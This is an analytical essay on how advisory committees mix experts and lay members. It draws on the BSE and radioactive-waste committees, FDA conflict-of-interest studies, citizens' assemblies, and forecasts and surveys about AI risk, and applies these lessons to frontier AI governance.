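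The Southwood committee warned of the danger to humans. Its estimate of the risk was too low, though perhaps defensible on the evidence of 1989, and the warning disappeared because nobody was responsible for repeating it once the committee had finished its work. A standing committee could have repeated it. The government created one in 1990, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), but filled it with scientists and often treated its advice as a decision. Ministers reviewed its make-up only after the crisis. In SEAC's *First Annual Report* (1998), its chairman noted that the membership had broadened and that the committee had new terms of reference.

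Eight British government bodies commissioned the economics consultancy OXERA to study how they obtained scientific advice. Its report, *Policy, Risk and Science* (2000), drew on eight case studies and more than 65 interviews. It recommended that people with a stake in a decision help identify problems, frame the scientific questions and choose the advisers, but not produce the scientific advice itself, because they might bias it without anyone noticing. This division lets lay members help identify hazards and leaves estimates to specialists, which fits the BSE case reasonably well. OXERA expected its recommendations to require substantial changes to existing practice.

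### Radioactive waste, 2003–06

The hazard of nuclear waste was already well known. The UK has produced or is committed to producing about 478,000 cubic metres of the more radioactive kinds of waste, some of which will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. A royal commission called for a long-term solution in 1976, but every attempt that followed failed, usually because of local opposition. In 1997 the government refused permission for an underground laboratory near Sellafield that would have tested whether the rock was suitable for a repository.

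In 2003 ministers asked the new Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to recommend a solution that would protect people and "inspire public confidence". It had a chair and twelve other members. The membership list in CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) includes an economist (the chair), social scientists, an environmental lawyer, a former army colonel who had run a children's cancer charity, and a former chair of Greenpeace UK. Two members had backgrounds in radiation protection or radiation biology. The terms of reference had listed skills in earth science, materials and civil engineering as desirable, but the membership list describes nobody as a geologist or a civil engineer.

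The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Radioactive Waste Management* (2004) expressed no confidence that the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) could understand the science of some disposal options. The Lords doubted that it could even be an "intelligent customer", able to judge the advice it bought. CoRWM relied heavily on a nuclear services company that managed its programme and might later bid for work arising from its recommendations. The Lords asked for more technical members or an expert subcommittee. They were also "astonished" that CoRWM had to start from a blank sheet and consider options such as firing the waste into space, when most authorities already favoured putting it underground.

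Several of the Lords had declared links to the nuclear industry or its supporters, so some of their impatience may have come from wanting new reactors. But two of CoRWM's own members soon made similar complaints. They were Keith Baverstock, a radiation health specialist who had worked for the World Health Organization, and David Ball, an expert in risk assessment. In *Editorial*, Baverstock and Ball (2008) described an atmosphere of antagonism to expertise of any kind, and a group of nearly half the members who knew each other and had settled on a direction before the work began. When the government rejected the Lords' criticism, it pointed to members with long careers in nuclear health and safety and in risk assessment. Lord Jenkin then asked in the chamber why one such member was suspended and another had stopped co-operating (Hansard, 2005). Ministers dismissed Baverstock that April, and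 Ball resigned. The environment department said Baverstock had not contributed enough, according to Baty's *Science lost in PR, nuclear duo warn*.

In July 2006 CoRWM recommended burying the waste deep underground, storing it safely until a repository was ready, and building the repository only where a community was willing to have it. The Lords and the Royal Society had already favoured this approach. The recommendation also undercut Baverstock and Ball's suspicion that some anti-nuclear members would prefer no solution, since unsolved waste was the best argument against new reactors.

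The missing expertise therefore did not lead CoRWM to an obviously bad answer, perhaps because it borrowed much of that expertise from outside. Specialist panels scored the options, and the committee consulted more than 200 technical experts, according to Physics World's *Nuclear waste should be buried*. The government still thought the next stage needed different people. It reconstituted the committee in October 2007 with a revised mix of expertise, according to CoRWM (2023), and some of the new members had worked in nuclear power, research or defence, according to World Nuclear News' *CoRWM returns for site selection process*. The new committee reviewed the earlier work in CoRWM's *Why Geological Disposal?* (2018) and reached the same conclusion.

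This is weak evidence that a mixed committee can do without specialists. International experts had already agreed on burial, so CoRWM only had to accept a good answer. A harder test would have been a question on which experts disagreed, such as Baverstock's subject. He thought new findings about how low doses of radiation damage cells had made the official risk estimates less certain. CoRWM did not replace him, and by his and Ball's account he had been its only health expert. The committee therefore lost the member most likely to warn that the official estimates might be too low, which would matter if a repository leaked.

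CoRWM's main contribution was to take seriously the risk that people living near a site would refuse it, which technical planners had underrated. Even so, the Lords predicted that the public would take little interest until the government named places, and that confidence would be won or lost at that stage. They were largely right. Cumbria County Council ended the first search in its area in 2013, and Lincolnshire County Council has since withdrawn from a later one. By November 2026 only parts of west Cumbria remained under consideration, according to *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026). A repository could open in the 2050s and cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. Until then the waste stays in surface stores, and the Lords warned in 2004 that terrorists might attack them.

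### Forecasts about AI

Forecasting tournaments compare expert and lay estimates of the same risk made at the same time, which the Cambridge, BSE and nuclear waste cases do not allow. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, asked 169 people about threats to humanity up to 2100. Eighty were experts on AI, pathogens, nuclear war, climate or such threats in general, and 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Most superforecasters have no training in the subjects they forecast, so they would count as lay members of an advisory body, though unusually able ones.

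For four months the participants made forecasts, argued in teams and could revise their answers. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median answers. In the first two rows, the experts are AI specialists.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
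| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| An AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

After months of hearing each other's arguments, the two sides had barely narrowed the gap between their estimates of extinction risk. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that discussion will lead a mixed committee to a shared estimate.

In 2025 the institute checked the 38 questions whose answers were known by then and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The experts were closer on AI, but both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred. On four questions about AI test results, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

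AI systems reached the olympiad gold standard in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of this at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%. The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The experts score 0.84, since (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters score 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. In 2022, a committee drawn from either group would have told a government not to expect a gold-standard result for years.

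These results do not show who is right about extinction, since people who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about 2100. The experts' better record on AI progress is still some reason to take their higher figures seriously, because anyone who expects AI to improve slowly will probably also expect less danger from it. But someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will become can still be wrong about what it will do.

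The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, adds the public to the comparison. It regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff, about 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts mostly agreed with the superforecasters, but expected faster progress where they differed. The public expected slower progress than either group. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, against 10% for the median member of the public, and that driverless cars would carry 20% of ride-hailing trips, against 12%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but if they prove too low, as those from 2022 did, the experts will be closest and the public furthest off.

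Lay members of a body that advises on frontier AI may underestimate how soon a capability will arrive, whereas Breyer and Sunstein worried that ordinary people exaggerate dangers. The body could correct the underestimate fairly easily by giving lay members specialists' forecasts and telling them how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Who is worried about AI

The public expects less from AI than experts do and worries about it more. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked the same questions of about 5,400 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Fifty-six per cent of the experts, but only 17% of the public, thought that AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Fifty-one per cent of the public was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The two groups gave similar answers on regulation,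 with more than half of each fearing that the government would do too little.

Whether experts are less worried about AI than other people depends on the worry and on the experts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more. Pew asked its experts about the country's prospects, and someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still see a 5% chance of disaster. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament had chosen to spend months on threats to humanity, so they may have been more worried than most of their field.

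In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first about 44%. Safety-first proposals were more popular in every country, though in China the difference could have been due to chance.

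People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, so that support is hard to dismiss as ignorance. But people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put safety ahead of innovation by a smaller margin than others did. Most expert members of advisory bodies come from that group. A government that relied on them alone would probably hear less about safety than its citizens want, even if all their risk estimates were correct.

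Surveys of this kind measure how much risk people will accept, which Cambridge's board also had to judge, but they don't measure whether the public would spot a danger that specialists had missed. Testing that would require an expert panel and a lay panel to each list the hazards of the same AI system before its release, and then someone to compare both lists with what went wrong.

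## Industry money among expert and lay members

Industry money can give advisory committee members a reason to play down the dangers they notice. Drug companies hire many of the doctors and scientists whom the FDA would like to consult, and they fund many of the patient groups that supply its lay members. Researchers have studied the experts' ties for twenty years but the lay members' ties much less, so the evidence on experts is firmer.

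### Financial ties and expert votes

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), one of the largest studies, examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 members of FDA drug committees cast between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than members with no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, someone tied only to the sponsor would have about a 60% chance, and someone on only the sponsor's advisory boards about 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

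Perhaps a consultant who works for five companies can risk displeasing one of them. Companies may also invite people onto their advisory boards because those people already think well of the drug, in which case the favorable opinion came before the money. Voting records cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either one gives an agency that wants impartial votes a reason to leave a sponsor's advisers off the panel.

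An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), found a different pattern in 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Favourable votes were weakly linked to ties to the sponsor's competitors but not to ties to the sponsor itself, though only 11 meetings had votes suitable for testing ties to the sponsor. Removing everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the result at any meeting. Some of these shifts are arithmetic, because removing supporters from a unanimous panel shrinks its majority.

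At one meeting outside their sample, members with industry ties did decide the result. When a panel reviewed Vioxx and two similar painkillers in 2005, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the panel would have advised taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Several studies have found no link between members' financial ties and their votes, but they are weak evidence that none exists. Khan and colleagues found none in 476 votes on gastrointestinal drugs, but only 33 of those votes came from members with ties to the sponsor. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4, a range that includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49. While working at the FDA, Lurie studied "appearance" conflicts, which are not legal conflicts but could make a reasonable person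 doubt a member's impartiality. He and his colleagues found no association with votes, though he concedes in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024) that the study was "not highly powered".

The link between industry ties and votes also depends on how a tie is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but members with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes.

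The size of the effect helps explain this. By Pham-Kanter's figures, replacing one untied member with someone tied only to the sponsor would add about a tenth of a "yes" vote on an evenly balanced question, and with someone who advises the sponsor, about a third. Ties will therefore rarely change a committee's advice unless several members have them, as several did in 2005.

### The shared pool

An agency that excludes everyone with an industry tie can lose expertise it needs. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) calls this problem the "shared pool" dilemma. Regulators and the companies they regulate value the same qualities in scientists, so both recruit from the same limited group. A 2005 panel on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

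McComas and colleagues surveyed 92 members who attended FDA committee meetings in 2003. On average, the members rated the committees 6.1 out of 7 for impartiality, which is unsurprising because they were rating a process they were part of. In their written comments, which are more informative, many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts of interest. One wrote that the FDA "prefers ignorance to perceived conflicts".

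Experts without financial conflicts are scarcer in some fields than in others. In *More Transparency Needed on Policies for Making Conflict of Interest Determinations*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) counted recusals, cases where an invited member stayed away because of a possible financial conflict. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the cancer drugs committee accounted for 26% of the invitations across 17 drug committees, but 46% of the recusals and 47% of the waivers. Companies probably need most of the leading cancer specialists to run their many trials.

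Across those committees, recusals outnumbered waivers 123 to 51. Lurie complains that critics concentrate on the waivers, which he compares to judging a sieve only by what slips through it. However, the screening depends on members' honesty, because FDA officials told the GAO that they rely on what members disclose. In 2019, the FDA also withdrew its public explanation of how it judges financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not published a new one.

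In 2007, Congress tightened the rules by capping the number of waivers. The cap fell each year until another law removed it in 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that the 2007 law led to a sharp fall in members' average expertise and an unexpected rise in votes for approval. The FDA also stopped having members vote in turn that year, which may explain the rise in approval votes but cannot explain the loss of expertise.

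Some committees have found enough people without industry ties. When Kennedy replaced the members of the vaccine committee ACIP in 2025, he wrote that most of them had received substantial funding from drug companies. According to PharmaVoice, an analysis published a few months later found that the rate of conflicts of interest had fallen from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024 on ACIP, and from 11% to zero on the FDA's vaccine committee. Khan and colleagues found that members with ties cast about a third of the votes on gastrointestinal drugs before 2006, but about a tenth after 2015.

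Whether it is worthwhile to exclude experts with industry ties depends on how much less accurate their replacements are. Suppose that eleven experts without ties are each right 70% of the time, whether the product is dangerous or safe, and that ties raise the odds of a "yes" vote by as much as Pham-Kanter found. The table shows how majority votes would turn out for 100 dangerous products and 100 safe ones.

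| Panel of eleven | Dangerous products recommended | Safe products rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, each right 70% of the time | 8 | 8 |
| Same skill, all tied only to the sponsor | 22 | 2 |
| Same skill, all advisers to the sponsor | 90 | 0 |
| Untied, each right 65% of the time | 15 | 15 |

The less skilled panel makes more mistakes than the panel with ordinary ties (30 versus 24), but it recommends fewer dangerous products. It is the better choice if recommending a dangerous product is at least twice as bad as rejecting a safe one. Real panels usually include only a few members with ties, so the ties would do less damage than in this comparison.

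### The groups that lay members come from

Few consumer or patient representatives consult for drug companies, but their organisations often take drug company money. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022 at which FDA drug committees voted. Kanter and Mankowitz looked for health charities and advocacy groups in which each representative held a leading role or was regularly active in the year of the meeting, then searched the groups' annual reports and websites for drug company donors. (Kanter published the earlier study of experts as Pham-Kanter.)

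At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug company funding. At 10.7%, the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. These figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed a group had no drug company donors if they could not identify any.

Patient representatives had ties to groups that received drug company money at 25.8% of meetings, and consumer representatives had them at 17.4%. The consumer figure is more surprising because that seat exists to represent the general public. On the nervous system committee, consumer representatives had such ties at 88.9% of meetings. Consumer representatives attended about six meetings each on average, so one or two appointees with ties can produce a figure that high.

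Many of the ties never came up at the meetings. Even when a representative named the group, nobody had to say who funded it. The FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. The agency may have known about some of the ties and allowed them, but it does not publish its decisions on appearance conflicts.

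Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure votes, so they cannot show whether representatives with these ties favoured the drugs. Patient representatives voted for approval more often than experts between 1997 and 2012, but possibly only because they had a stake in getting a treatment. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, reports that links with advocacy groups were associated with votes both for and against approval.

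*Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of patient organisations. In the typical questionnaire survey, 62% of the groups reported industry funding. Typically, 29% of the groups known to have such funding acknowledged it on their websites.

One example is the Quebec group Coalition Priorité Cancer. In 2011 it successfully lobbied the health minister to reject an official body's advice not to pay for three lung cancer drugs. It had received money from 13 drug companies, including the makers of those three drugs. Its records showed persistent lobbying for insurers to cover cancer drugs but no attempt to get manufacturers to cut prices. The members may have sincerely wanted the drugs and neglected a cause that their donors disliked. A search for biased votes would miss this kind of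 influence.

Money and opinion are most closely linked among people who have no vote. Anyone may speak during the public part of an FDA meeting, and the 2026 review of 18 studies found that speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of supporting the drug. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, read the transcripts of 161 meetings held between 2015 and 2023 and found that 43% of speakers reported a conflict of interest. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that when the FDA considered a drug from Sprout Pharmaceuticals, many of the speakers who supported it had accepted money from the company, for travel for example, or represented groups in a campaign coalition.

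Some of these speakers would have supported the drug even if the company had not paid for their travel, because companies naturally invite patients who did well on it. But the link between funding and support is another reason to doubt that public testimony can replace a seat on the committee. The FDA can exclude a committee member with a conflict of interest, but it only encourages public speakers to disclose theirs.

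It is hard to say whether companies influence experts or lay representatives more easily, because researchers mostly count money paid to the experts themselves but money paid to the representatives' groups. A professor whose department depends on company grants is in much the same position as the director of a charity that does, and a search of universities' donors as thorough as Kanter and Mankowitz's would probably find many such professors. Current rules leave lay representatives more exposed to company influence, because the FDA asks experts in detail about shares and consulting fees but barely asks representatives about their groups' donors.

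### Public members on medical boards

Members of a profession may also go easy on one another without any payment, because they share training, colleagues and a sense of what is normal. Researchers can test this with US state medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, because the boards differ in how many seats they give to public members, who are not physicians. The boards are regulators, not advisory bodies.

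Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, compared each board with itself at different times between 1993 and 2003, so that lasting differences between states would not distort the results. Boards with more members and more staff per doctor disciplined doctors more often. So did boards that could decide cases without consulting the rest of the state government. The share of public members made no detectable difference.

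Law and Hansen's results suggest that staff and independence mattered more than public members in getting the boards to discipline a larger share of doctors. The boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s and 0.14% in 1981, and the rate then rose eightfold by the mid-1990s. Boards were adding public members as the rate rose, but they were also gaining money, staff and independence.

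The study provides less evidence about lay majorities. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that public members made up 46% of Rhode Island's board, one of the higher shares, which still left physicians in the majority. Some public members are not really outsiders, and the newspaper found that one of Hawaii's two had close ties to physicians. Others may know too little about medicine to challenge the doctors. Patient Safety Learning (2021) reported that more than half of public members nationally had no measurable medical experience or background. The number of disciplinary actions also does not show whether the boards punished the right doctors.

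More recent figures loosely fit Law and Hansen's result. In Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Ohio's rate was almost 11 times neighbouring Indiana's. Delaware ranked near the bottom, although the Honolulu newspaper had put the share of public members on Delaware's board at 44%.

### Depending on the company for the facts

Even members with no financial or professional ties often get their information from the company whose product they are judging. In 2020 the FDA and the drug company Biogen prepared a joint briefing document for the committee reviewing aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Congressional investigators later found that the two had worked closely for months before the meeting. According to Lurie, who wants the agency to ban joint documents, the FDA had given Biogen the draft text of its review. The investigators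 counted nine joint documents, and the FDA has since prepared three more for meetings on cancer drugs.

The committee opposed aducanumab despite the shared document, so such a document does not always produce the advice the company wants. But it removes a useful warning, because members who receive separate documents can see where the agency's scientists disagree with the company. Losing that warning probably hurts lay members more, since a statistician may notice a missing analysis on their own.

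### Choosing advisers on AI

The pool of experts shared by industry and advisory bodies is probably at least as small for frontier AI as for cancer drugs. Many of the people who know how to test the models have worked for a developer or rely on one for grants, contracts or computing power. Former employees may also own shares. In 2006 the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. A former employee of a leading AI developer could easily exceed both limits.

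Pham-Kanter's results suggest being strictest with people whose only ties are to the developer under review, especially its paid advisers, and more relaxed about people who have worked for several rivals. That makes sense when the question is whether one company should release one model, because its competitors may gain if it has to wait. It makes less sense when a government asks for advice on rules for the whole industry, because every developer might prefer weaker rules, so ties to several of them would not cancel out.

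A body can still use the knowledge of people it excludes from voting. McComas and colleagues suggest bringing in experts with conflicts of interest as non-voting members. An AI body could likewise question a developer's former safety staff and then vote without them. It should also ask any group that nominates a lay member to name its donors, including any AI companies, their founders, and campaigners against AI.

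Screening members for financial interests would not remove professional loyalty. An AI researcher with no shares may still have friends at the companies, hope to work there one day, or take it for granted that someone will build the next model. The experience of the medical boards suggests that adding a few public members would not do much about this, and that having its own staff and the freedom to act without a ministry's approval may matter more to an advisory body. The body could also appoint specialists from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or laboratory safety, who understand much of the evidence but do not depend on AI companies for their careers.

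Dependence on developers for information may be the hardest problem, because they hold the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong in use. An outside evaluator who needs a developer's permission to run the next test has a reason to soften criticism after the last one, even if the developer pays them nothing. Citizens chosen by lottery have no such reason, but they are less likely to know which tests the developer left out. A government could give the advisory body a legal right to examine models and records, and fund the body's own tests. The body would then need several members or staff with enough expertise to decide what to ask for, and some of the best candidates would have worked for the developers.

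## Whether lay members hold their own against experts, organisers and politicians

Citizens chosen by lottery usually have no financial stake in the industry, but they depend on other people for most of what they learn about the subject. Experts explain it to them, organisers choose the experts and set the agenda, and on some bodies politicians join the discussions. Any of these groups could lead a lay majority to a conclusion that suits its own interests. Evidence should be able to change members' minds, but the risk is that they adopt a view because of who holds it, or never hear the alternatives.

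### How far experts shape the result

Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviewed 92 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies and found substantial evidence that experts influence both the discussion and the recommendations. Experts can frame the issue, put topics on the agenda, draw on knowledge that members cannot check, and win deference because of their status. Facilitators can also pass on the experts' framing. These effects were strongest when time was short, when the subject was highly technical, and when organisers chose the experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Members consistently reached their own judgements about what they had heard when they had more time, neutral facilitators, and experts who disagreed with each other.

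Newig's conditions are plausible, but an assembly with plenty of time probably also has a bigger budget and better organisers, so it is hard to tell how much each condition matters. Frontier AI would not meet at least two of them well, because the subject is highly technical and many of the available experts have worked for the same few companies.

Müller, Kennedy and Maher, in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, studied how experts' words affected discussion at Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, which considered abortion among other subjects. They used software to transcribe more than 380,000 words spoken there and to estimate how much of each session dealt with each topic. Topics from an expert's talk came up more in the discussions that followed but did not dominate them, and this held under several ways of measuring topics. Members reacted less strongly to testimony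 from women, which suggests that they were not responding to content alone. The method measures what members talked about but not whether they agreed, so a member who attacked an expert's claim would look much the same as one who repeated it.

Researchers in Finland tested influence on opinions more directly. In March 2021 they ran a weekend-long online panel about Covid restrictions, which 70 people completed. They varied whether members questioned health experts first or lawyers and social scientists first. They expected health experts to increase support for restrictions, lawyers and social scientists to reduce it, and whichever group spoke first to have more effect. Members' opinions did change, but neither the experts' field nor the order had a systematic effect. However, a panel of 70 could easily miss a modest effect, and after a year of the pandemic most members must already have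 had firm views.

The clearest case of citizens rejecting expert advice comes from France. The Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 randomly selected people for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. About 130 experts spoke to them or helped them write proposals. Experts repeatedly recommended a carbon tax, and early questionnaires showed that a small majority of members privately favoured one. But the members rejected the tax in a full session, and none of their 149 proposals included a national carbon tax.

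That vote shows that the experts did not control the result, but it may also reflect pressure from the loudest members, a few of whom angrily told the speaker not to treat them like children. A carbon tax was also a familiar subject, since the government's attempt to introduce one had set off the Yellow Vest protests in 2018. On home insulation, which had drawn few protests, the members quickly adopted the experts' idea of compulsory renovation, though they added subsidies so that poorer households would pay nothing. Most people know much less about safety tests for AI models than about taxes or lockdowns, so the French and Finnish results may overstate how well citizens would resist AI specialists.

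### What the witnesses thought of the jurors

Three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013–14, provide evidence from the expert witnesses' point of view. The juries had 47 members in total and met in Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby; Helensburgh, where a developer had proposed one; and Aberfeldy, which already had one. Each jury met on two Saturdays and heard five expert witnesses: one supposedly neutral, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Seven people filled these roles across the three juries, and researchers interviewed all of them about six months later.

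The organisers had asked the witnesses to help the jurors think the question through, but at least three witnesses believed their job was to educate the jurors. Four doubted the jurors could learn much in the time available. Each witness thought only their own evidence was sound.

The jurors were more capable than the witnesses expected. They questioned whether the neutral witness was neutral, and used most of their questions to check facts and clear up points they had not understood. The interviews do not measure how much the witnesses swayed anyone, but a witness who thinks jurors can't follow the evidence is likely to simplify it, leaving out complications that the jurors then cannot question.

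### Organisers and the choice of speakers

Organisers can bias an assembly without meaning to. In the Scottish project, a steering group with members from different sides drew up a list of possible witnesses. The organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven, and one of the seven was a steering group member who stepped in because nobody else would. All the witnesses were men, and those who spoke in favour of wind farms all worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. None received a fee, so the people most likely to give up a Saturday were those whose job or cause was tied to the subject.

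The French convention had a more serious problem. A committee of 15 people set the agenda, decided the procedures and chose most of the speakers, and researchers could not watch its meetings. Seven of the committee's members came from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the official consultative body hosting the convention. President Macron had talked of replacing the Council, so it badly needed the event to succeed. The citizens' final report was supposed to be about emissions, but it also recommended a larger role for the Council in public participation. This recommendation served the organisers' interests, though nobody has shown that Council members planted the idea, and the citizens may simply have liked their hosts.

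Members of the convention did push back against the organisers. When Macron invited them to dinner at his official residence, they insisted that he come to a working session instead. When lawyers turned the proposals into legal language, the Council's members on the committee argued that the citizens should not vote on the lawyers' wording. The committee compromised by letting the citizens reject any text that misrepresented them, and they rejected five of the 95 texts.

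One remedy is to let members choose the speakers. *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, reports that members of the Dutch climate assembly, which met from January to September 2025, decided as far as possible which experts to invite and what information to receive. But people new to a subject don't know whom to ask, and may pick speakers who already agree with them. Citizens' juries on nuclear power in South Australia used a reasonable compromise. The organisers chose the first day's witnesses, and the jurors then picked others from a list of people who had contributed to an official inquiry.

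### Politicians as members

Some governments have given politicians seats beside the citizens. Assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario had excluded politicians, and the main parties then stayed silent during the referendums on the assemblies' proposals. Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. Including politicians probably helped the recommendations get a hearing in parliament, although critics had expected the politicians to take over.

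In *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019) surveyed members at eight weekend meetings about whether some participants tended to dominate the discussion. Fourteen per cent of the citizens' answers and 9% of the politicians' were yes, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the nine citizens they interviewed were also content. One said of the politicians, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up."

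Note-takers at the small tables ticked a sheet each time someone spoke. They recorded 560 contributions from citizens and 356 from politicians. The politicians held a third of the seats and made 39% of the contributions, about a quarter more per seat than the citizens. (Farrell and colleagues treat the 39% as already adjusted for the size of the two groups, but it is the raw share.) A brief "I agree" counted the same as a long speech, so the gap in speaking time could be larger.

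Politicians may have affected the result on electoral reform. They supported most of the changes under discussion more strongly than the citizens did, but were less keen to change the system that had elected them. During the weekends on that subject, 25% of the members who had favoured change turned against it, while 18% of its opponents moved the other way. On same-sex marriage and several other topics, opinion moved clearly towards change. Farrell and colleagues suspect that the politicians influenced the shift on electoral reform, but their statistical evidence is thin and no citizens-only group discussed the same question for comparison. British Columbia's assembly, which had no politicians, did recommend a new electoral system, but it wanted to replace first-past-the-post, whereas Ireland's system was already proportional.

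### The British experiment

In 2015 a group of British universities and campaigners ran two assemblies to compare the two designs, one in Sheffield with only citizens and one in Southampton that also included local politicians. Each met over two weekends to discuss whether power should move from central government to new regional bodies. The Southampton assembly was meant to have 30 citizens and 15 politicians, according to Eichler (2016), but the Southern Policy Centre's *Assembly South report* (2016) records 23 citizens and six councillors. Only three of the councillors came to the second session, according to Carson's *Should politicians deliberate alongside citizens?* (2021).

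Citizens in the Southampton assembly, which included politicians, were more likely to feel that some members dominated than citizens in the Sheffield assembly, which did not. Most of those who felt this had the politicians in mind. In *Democracy Matters*, Flinders, Ghose and colleagues (2016) concluded that including politicians made the discussion worse, at least in the short term. This is weak evidence by itself, because there was only one assembly of each kind, with different people in each, and one or two overbearing councillors could account for the whole difference.

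Farrell and colleagues suggest that the Irish members got on better because they had many more weekends to get used to each other. One Irish politician remembered a citizen at the first meeting urging the others not to let the politicians do all the talking, and said the tension soon faded. But the weekend surveys do not fit this explanation very well, because complaints about domination were slightly more common at the fourth, fifth and eighth weekends than at the earlier ones. Those meetings dealt with the electoral system and parliamentary reform, the subjects that politicians knew best and had most at stake in. The Southampton assembly spent both its weekends on such a subject, the future of local government, with local councillors in the room.

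If how well lay members hold their own depends more on the subject than on the time available, a body advising on rules for frontier AI should be wary of giving seats to developers' employees, however long it meets. Those employees would know more than the other members and have the most to lose.

In 2018 the Finnish municipality of Korsholm held public discussions about merging with the neighbouring city of Vasa. The 225 participants met in 22 small groups, with about one politician to every three citizens. *When citizens met politicians* (Strandberg, Berg and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,404 contributions and found that, although each group had a trained facilitator, politicians spoke more than their share, partly because citizens kept asking them questions. The politicians also gave better reasons for their views. In questionnaires afterwards, citizens were no more likely than politicians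 to say the discussion had been unequal.

The politicians in Korsholm talked more without making people feel dominated, on a subject that mattered a great deal to councillors. But the participants had volunteered and most of them opposed the merger, so there may have been little to disagree about. The Irish note-takers' sheets and surveys, like the Finnish results, suggest that people do not resent a well-informed member who speaks more than they do, particularly if that member is answering their question. But citizens who feel comfortable may still have been influenced, and comparing their opinions before and after the discussion, as in Ireland, is a better way to check for this than asking them.

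### Facilitators, rotating tables and secret ballots

The Irish convention used three main safeguards. Trained facilitators ran the small tables and tried to give each member an equal chance to speak. The organisers mixed citizens and politicians at tables of about eight and changed the seating between meetings, so a forceful politician could not work on the same few citizens for months and a party's members could not settle at one table. Finally, members voted by secret ballot, so citizens could disagree with a politician they had just sat beside, and party leaders could not check whether their own members had followed instructions.

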